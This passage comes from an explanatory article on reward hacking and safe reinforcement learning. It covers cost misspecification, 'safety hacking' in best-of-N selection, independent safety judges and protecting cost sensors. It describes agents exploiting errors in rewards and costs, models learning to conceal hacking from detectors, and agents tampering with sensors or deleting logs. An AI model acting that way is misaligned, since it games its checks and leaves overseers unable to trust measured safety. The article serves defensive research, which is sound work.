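A different approach is to make the reward itself less misleading. Singha, whose point that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still hack its reward came up earlier, proposes discounting rewards that look unreliable. The method uses two warning signs. Five value estimates, trained from different starting points, may disagree about how good an action is, and human annotators may disagree about its reward. With the settings in the experiments, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

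average estimate / (1 + model disagreement + annotator disagreement)

where each disagreement is a standard deviation. An action with an estimated value of 8 and disagreements of 1 and 2 scores only 2. A more modest action worth 5, with disagreements of 0.1 and 0.15, scores 4 and wins.

Singha tested this on grids where the goal is worth 10 points and each visit to a trap square earns 4, although the true objective penalises traps. On the largest grid, an ordinary learning agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, and the discounting agent visited them 274 times. An agent trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, the method that solves for the cost weight at every update, made about 4,301 visits. Its cost limit was 0.5, so its cost presumably didn't count trap visits, and the result is weak evidence of how a constraint that does count them would perform.

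The discounting agent avoided the traps but doesn't seem to have reached the goal reliably. Its average reward was 1.23, whereas walking straight to the goal would earn about 8. In a separate test on the smallest grid, trap visits fell only from 16.2 to 13.5 when the agent measured both kinds of disagreement, but to about zero when it also acted on them by discounting.

The method assumes that rewards tend to be most wrong where disagreement is greatest. The test made this true by design, because one of the three simulated annotators was far noisier at the traps than elsewhere. Real annotators may agree on a mistaken reward, and value estimates trained on the same data may share its errors.

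The formula also fails when values are negative, because uncertainty then raises an action's score. An action worth −8 with a total disagreement of 3 scores −2, so the agent prefers it to a predictable action worth −4. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers an action's score covers only positive values.

Singha suggests combining discounting with constraints. This would work best if the designer discounted only the reward, because discounting an uncertain cost too would make poorly understood harms look small. Adding a margin to the cost where estimates disagree would be safer. An adaptive multiplier also suits this combination because it can readjust when discounting shrinks the rewards.

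### Screening experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, let the agent decide whether to learn from a suspicious reward at all. Their agent stores its experience one step at a time and first trains on data that contain no hacking. After that, it handles each new step as follows:

1. If the reward is close to what its reward model predicted, the agent stores the step and learns from it normally.
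2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step and one without.
3. It estimates how well each copy would perform, using its present reward model and value estimates.
4. It keeps the new step if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the step and restarts the episode.

In one test, a simulated robot arm has to reach a target, but a hidden button gives a 50-point bonus if the arm stays in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. A copy of the agent that learns from this bonus will tend to go to the button. The current reward model gives credit only for reaching the target, so it scores that copy lower and the agent discards the bonus.

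If the estimated performance of each copy is within ε of its true performance, then under the rule the agent will reject any step that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, and will never reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The margin is 2ε because the two estimates can err in opposite directions. For example, if ε is 3 and the true values are 20 without the step and 10 with it, the estimates can come no closer than 17 and 13, so the agent rejects the step.

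In four grid tasks and three robot simulations, each run ten times, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The grid tasks included the absent supervisor and tomato tasks described earlier. In the tomato task, the method worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

Much of the protection came from the clean starting data. Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the initial reward model and accepting every step, which worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Screening helped where the frozen model contained errors, as in the absent-supervisor task. With no clean data at all, an agent trained with the full method hacked as much as an ordinary agent in the task where they tested this. Screening also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

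Replacing suspicious rewards with large penalties worked less well than discarding the steps that produced them. The penalised steps stay in the agent's memory, so its copies no longer learn the hack, and comparing the copies becomes a less reliable way to detect it.

Their experiments have no separate safety cost, and adding one would require some care. If the agent discards a suspicious step that includes a crash, it loses the evidence that the action is dangerous. A copy that learns about a real danger may become more careful and earn less reward, which could lead the agent to reject useful safety information. A designer could avoid both problems by screening only the reward and always learning from the cost.

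### Hacks that the measure doesn't recognise

A cap on hacking limits only the hacks that its measure detects. IR³ needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hack it is meant to remove, so someone must already have noticed that hack. Features that identify padding, for instance, may not detect rigged software tests. If a model switches from padding to rigging tests, measured hacking can fall below the cap while actual hacking stays the same or rises.

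Screening similarly misses hacks that the agent's reward model already values. Opryshko and colleagues give the CoastRunners boat as an example. If the reward model has learned that collecting targets is worth points, circling to collect them looks like an improvement, and the agent accepts the experience. They recommend better reward design for such cases.

Training a model against a hacking detector can also teach it to conceal its hacking. A designer should therefore judge the finished model with an evaluation that was not used in training, and have people read some of the responses that the detector did not flag.

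## Testing whether the agent exploits errors in the cost

A cost can be wrong in the same ways as a reward, so critics say that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues replied in 2019 with one argument and several conjectures.

### The 2019 reply

The argument is that designers don't have to write costs by hand, because people can teach an agent costs the same way they teach it rewards. Safe RLHF later did this, but a learned cost can still be wrong.

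Ray and colleagues conjecture that separate constraints make safety requirements easier to learn, easier to transfer between tasks and more reliable in practice. They reason that an algorithm learns faster when it searches a smaller and more useful set of solutions, and that dividing instructions into things to do and things not to do narrows the search. Their benchmark doesn't test transfer between tasks or learning from people.

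Later experiments give the transfer conjecture some support. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* learned constraints from a simulated four-legged robot and applied them to a point robot with a different reward and to the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Both performed at expert level. Constraints from two rival learning methods ruled out so many actions that the agents earned less reward than an agent trained without constraints. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) learned constraints from demonstrations with one object and reused them with other objects in simulated tray-carrying, wiping and wall-following.

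These tasks all resemble the ones the constraints came from. A cost learned from chat responses might transfer less well to an agent that runs code. Reusing a cost also carries its errors into the new task, where a different reward may make them worth exploiting.

### When a wrong cost still protects

A wrong cost can still keep an agent safe if it never underestimates the harm. Suppose that for every policy π

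C_true(π) ≤ C_measured(π)

If training keeps the measured cost within the limit d, then

C_true(π) ≤ C_measured(π) ≤ d

and the true cost is within the limit too. One way to meet this condition is to make sure that no single action has too low a cost. With F(s, a) again as the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, the gap between the two totals is

C_measured(π) − C_true(π) = sum over all s and a of F(s, a) × (c_measured(s, a) − c_true(s, a))

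The counts F can't be negative. If c_measured is at least c_true for every action, the gap can't be negative either, whatever the policy or the reward.

In this invented example, a delivery robot makes ten trips per shift, and the limit is 2 units of damage per shift.

| Route | Reward per trip | True cost | Cautious cost | Cautious cost with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
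| Park path | 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alley | 9 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

With the true cost, the best policy is to take the park path every time, for a reward of 80 and damage of 2. With the cautious cost, the robot can take the park path on only five trips and must take the main road on the others. The reward falls to 65 and the true damage to 1, which is within the limit.

In the last column, the alley's measured cost is too low, so the robot takes the alley on every trip and earns 90. The measured cost is 1, but the true cost is 10, five times the limit. The overestimate for the park path doesn't help, because the robot no longer goes there.

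### Why this asks less than a correct ranking

A reward is safe to maximise only if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues showed that this is almost impossible to guarantee. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for learned world models. When the set of policies is large, a learned model is essentially certain to rank some of them wrongly.

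A cost can rank policies wrongly and still keep the agent's true cost within the limit. Suppose the cautious cost were 1.5 for the park path and 1.2 for the alley, although the alley is more dangerous. The robot would then take the alley on an average of 1.67 trips per shift and the main road on the rest. Its true cost would be 1.67, which is within the limit.

A correct ranking isn't enough for a cost, however. Costs of 0, 0.02 and 0.1 are a tenth of the true ones, so they rank every route and policy correctly, but they would let the robot take the alley on every trip. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same distinction for learned estimates. An estimated reward works as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas an underestimated cost can make the policy unsafe.

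A designer can always avoid underestimates by giving every action the worst possible cost, but then there may be no feasible policy.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

The practical difficulty is to overestimate by enough but not too much. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out a margin for agents that practise in a learned simulator. Such an agent can underestimate harm even if it knows the cost of every state, because the simulator may predict the wrong next state. They prove that

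C_true(π) ≤ the expected discounted total, in the simulator, of c(s, a) + γβ·u(s, a)

where γ is the discount factor, β reflects how large future costs can be, and u(s, a) is an upper bound on the simulator's error for that action. A policy that keeps the right-hand side within the limit is also within it in the real world.

For problems with a finite number of states, Ma and colleagues give a formula for u that holds with high probability, but it often makes u so large that no policy is feasible. Their practical version uses κ/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, so the margin falls from κ/2 after 4 tries to κ/10 after 100. After each real episode, κ rises if the cost was above the limit and falls if it was below. This resembles the multiplier's update, except that κ changes the estimated cost instead of its weight. Adjusting κ this way weakens the guarantee,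 because κ may start too low and rise only after a real violation.

Other methods also build in caution:

- *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its estimate of danger to err on the high side, which gives an upper bound on the expected probability of failure.
- *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several cost estimates and uses an upper confidence bound, so the estimate is higher where they disagree.
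- *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) keeps a cautious policy in reserve and switches to it before an upper bound on the total cost reaches the limit.
- *C-MCTS* (2023) retrains its cost estimate on the unsafe runs that underestimates cause. Overestimates remain, but they only make the agent more cautious.

These margins cover only harms that the cost already defines. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes underestimating a specified hazard from leaving a hazard out of the cost altogether. If nobody assigned a cost to breaking vases, the estimates of that cost will all be zero, and their agreement will look like certainty.

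### A multiplier that rises without effect

An adaptive multiplier can't correct this kind of error either. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, train agents on predicted costs but set λ from the cost of real episodes. They show where this fails with a counterexample in which an agent has two actions and a cost limit of 0. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost model was never trained on an example of the harm, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both.

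In training, the cost model predicts zero cost for the unsafe action, so that action scores 1 − λ × 0 = 1. The safe action scores 0, so the agent chooses the unsafe one whatever the value of λ. Each real episode breaks the limit, so λ rises indefinitely, but the agent's behaviour never changes. Real measurements detect the violation, but the agent can't learn to avoid it until the cost model predicts different costs for the two actions. Retraining the cost model on the recorded violations could make it do so.

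### Safety hacking

Even a cost model with few errors can fail badly if the agent, or a procedure acting for it, searches among many options. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study this in a common way of running language models. The model writes N responses to a prompt, a learned safety filter rejects some, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring response that remains. They define *safety hacking* as choosing a response that passes the filter but is unsafe.

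The filter first admits some unsafe responses (*contamination*). Choosing the response with the highest reward can then favour those unsafe responses over the safe ones (*amplification*). Improving the filter reduces contamination, but amplification depends on the reward model.

Suppose each response has a probability p of being unsafe, passing the filter and scoring higher than any safe response could. If at least one of the N responses is like this, the procedure returns an unsafe response. The chance that none of them is like this is (1 − p)ᴺ, so

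P(unsafe response) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.01, the chance is at least 1 percent for one response, 63 percent for 100 and 99 percent for 500. It rises because more responses give the procedure more opportunities to find one of the filter's mistakes, while the filter's accuracy stays the same.

Safe responses can compete if some of them score highly too. For any score t, let a be the probability that a response passes, is safe and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe response. The procedure must return an unsafe response if no safe one scores above t and at least one unsafe one does, so

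P(unsafe response) ≥ (1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ

If b is 0.01 and a is 0.001, the guaranteed minimum is 57 percent for 100 responses and 60 percent for 500. As N grows, the outcome depends on which group has more of the very highest scores. If unsafe responses increasingly dominate those scores, the chance of returning one approaches certainty.

A small average error therefore doesn't protect against exploitation. In one of the paper's constructed cases, a fraction ε of responses are unsafe, pass the filter and get the highest reward. If ε is 0.001, the filter is right 99.9 percent of the time, but picking the highest-reward response that passes from 3,000 samples gives a 95 percent chance of choosing an unsafe one.

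### Testing the mechanism

Wachi and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with three classes of output. Safe outputs that pass the filter make up 39 percent, unsafe outputs that pass make up 1 percent, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60 percent. The true reward is 0.8 for the safe outputs and 0.2 for the unsafe ones that pass. The learned reward is the true reward plus random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe outputs and 1.0 for the unsafe ones that pass.

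The unsafe share of returned outputs rose from 2.3 percent with one sample to 99.96 percent with 8,192, while the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the accepted outputs kept the unsafe share near its original level. When safe and unsafe outputs had the same amount of reward error, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 samples. So the failure came from choosing the highest reward when unsafe outputs had larger errors, not from drawing more samples alone.

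The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 adversarial prompts. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and also tried ShieldGemma as the filter. They ranked the responses with Beaver, the reward model from the Safe RLHF project, and then with Skywork, another reward model. A separate classifier from HarmBench judged whether the chosen response was unsafe.

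| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, 1 sample | Unsafe, 256 samples | No safe response had passed | Unsafe response outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The last two columns split the unsafe choices at 256 samples by cause, and add up to the total apart from rounding. With more samples, it became rarer for every accepted response to be unsafe, so the rise in unsafe choices under Beaver came entirely from unsafe responses that outscored safe ones. The ShieldGemma result suggests the same, but its rise of 2.7 percentage points is small given standard errors of about 1 point on each figure.

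Beaver and Skywork ranked the same responses after the same filtering, so the reversal must come from their rankings. Among responses that passed the filter, unsafe ones were more common at the highest Beaver scores, while safe ones were more common at the highest Skywork scores. This is probably because Beaver was trained on the Safe RLHF helpfulness rankings, which do not account for harm.

If this explanation is right, separating the reward from the cost makes errors in the cost more serious, because the reward no longer discourages harm. A designer could choose a reward model that scores safe responses higher, but that would put part of the judgement about harm back into the reward.

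### Choosing less aggressively

Wachi and colleagues suggest *constrained pessimistic sampling*, which picks one accepted response at random and favours those with higher rewards. It first clips each reward r to a fixed range, then gives the response a weight of

max(0, (r − τ)/β)

where β controls how cautious the choice is, and τ is set so that the average weight is 1. Suppose three accepted responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, τ is 1 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response has a two-thirds chance of selection. With β = 0.1, the method always picks the best one, just as ordinary selection does.

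The largest possible weight is 1 plus the width of the reward range divided by β. In the simulation, rewards ranged from 0 to 4 and β was 1, so no accepted output could be more than five times as likely to be returned as under a random choice. Unsafe outputs made up 2.5 percent of those accepted, so they could make up at most 12.5 percent of those returned, however many samples were drawn. The measured share of unsafe outputs among those returned stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 percent. With β at 0.02, that share rose to 15 percent at 8,192 samples.

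This method limits amplification but doesn't remove unsafe responses that have passed the filter. It can also do worse than picking the highest-scoring response when the reward model favours safe responses. With Skywork and 256 samples, it returned unsafe responses 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for picking the highest-scoring one.

### Robots that choose among predicted actions

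*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated robots. At each decision, the robot samples N short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates each sequence, scores it for safety and task progress, and picks the one with the best total. The researchers made the verifier inaccurate, for instance by adding errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects.

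They distinguish two ways the robot can choose an unsafe action. In an *accepted* unsafe choice, the verifier predicts the violation, but the task score outweighs it, as when a fixed penalty is too low. In a *missed* unsafe choice, the verifier predicts no violation. Rejecting every action with a predicted violation prevents only the accepted choices.

When Khattar and colleagues applied this rule to recorded decisions with position errors, the number of missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Some of the rise may be due to the counting, which leaves out decisions where the verifier rejected every option, as it did in 268 decisions with 5 candidates. Missed unsafe choices also rose in two tests where the verifier misjudged how strongly the arm responds to commands, from 17 to 50 in one and from 16 to 42 in the other.

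More candidates still helped slightly on average. Across 60 test cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 with the faulty verifiers lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. With a perfect verifier it fell to 4.5 percent, so the errors cancelled most of the safety gain. The results were worse in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks involving people, with a verifier that overestimated the arm's response, violations rose from 10 to 18 percent when the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. The researchers chose that group after seeing the results, although the rise also appeared when they added more runs.

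Choosing at random with a preference for higher scores lowered violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent for one type of verifier error, but the best setting varied with the type of error. Khattar and colleagues also tried refitting the weights on safety and task progress. With position errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose slightly.

### From selecting outputs to training agents

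Wachi and colleagues' theory covers independent samples from a fixed model, filtered once and then ranked. It doesn't cover training, or an agent that revises its plan after seeing its scores. They suspect that such procedures could amplify errors more, but haven't shown it.

Extending the result to trained agents is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Like selection, training favours behaviour that earns a high reward at a low measured cost. Its effect may be larger, because it also changes what the agent produces next. If 1 percent of a model's responses exploit the filter, training could raise that share, while drawing more samples would not. But training usually penalises drift from the starting model, and designers can collect new safety labels between rounds, both of which could limit the effect. The 63 and 99 percent figures don't apply to a trained agent, so a designer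 has to test for the effect directly.

### Using an independent safety judge

The test needs a second measure of harm that was not used in training or filtering. It can come from a person, a more accurate simulator or a different safety model. Suppose the cost model and the second measure each miss 10 percent of unsafe outputs. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of unsafe outputs escape both. If they miss the same outputs, the test detects none of the unsafe outputs that pass the cost model.

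*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent and its checker can share errors if they use the same base model, and so keep confirming each other's mistakes. A judge should therefore have a different base model and different training data from both the agent and the cost model. People should also label a random sample to measure how much harm the judge misses. They should be free to report any harm they notice, because a judge that uses the same list of harms as the cost will miss the same ones.

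### Comparing measured and true cost

The designer can then compare the cost model's scores with the judge's as optimisation increases, as in the earlier comparison of proxy and gold rewards, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* plots against the model's distance from its starting point. To vary the amount of optimisation for a cost, the designer can use saved versions from different stages of training, or increasing numbers of samples, and keep the prompts or starting positions the same.

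| Measured cost | Judge's cost | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | Within the limit and steady | No sign of exploitation |
| Within the limit | Rising | The agent is exploiting errors in the cost |
| Falling | Steady | Training is lowering the score without reducing harm |
| Above the limit while λ keeps rising | Steady and above the limit | The cost used in training may miss the harm |

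The last row applies when λ depends on real measurements, as in Shmueli and Shperberg's example. If the model chooses among samples, the designer should also record the harm from choosing randomly among accepted outputs. If harm from the random choices stays steady but harm from the highest-scoring outputs rises, the reward ranking is causing the increase.

A designer can also estimate in advance when selection will become risky. If 10 of 5,000 labelled samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore nearly all the safe ones, then p is about 0.002. The chance of an unsafe choice would reach about 63 percent when selecting from 500 samples. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, and a few high-scoring safe responses would lower the risk.

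### Reading the high-reward cases that pass

Random checks can easily miss the unsafe outputs that optimisation will favour. Suppose 10,000 outputs pass the filter and 10 of them are unsafe, all among the 100 with the highest rewards. A random sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of the 10, whereas reading the 100 outputs with the highest rewards would find them all.

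The designer can add these cases to the cost model's training data, retrain the agent and repeat the test. A single repair isn't enough, because the agent may switch to another error that previously earned it less reward. The designer still needs random samples to estimate the overall rate of harm, because a sample of high scorers would exaggerate it.

### Protecting the cost sensors

An agent that can tamper with the cost measurement can lower its measured cost without finding an error to exploit. A robot could cover its collision sensor, and a software agent could delete the log of its file changes. Qi and colleagues list false or manipulated observations among the risks for agents, and recommend logs that reveal tampering. The cost should therefore come from sensors and logs that the agent has no permission to change, preferably on a separate machine.

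A missing reading should count as a high cost. If it counts as zero, the easiest way for the agent to stay within the cost limit is to disconnect the sensor. Counting it as high may stop the robot unnecessarily when a sensor has a genuine fault, but the measured cost doesn't fall below the true cost.

The designer can test the whole system by staging violations, such as pushing a padded dummy into the robot's path or planting a forbidden file access, and counting how many of them the cost records. These tests should cover the situations that the trained agent seeks out. A sensor that works in the middle of the room may have a blind spot in the corner where the robot has learned to drive.
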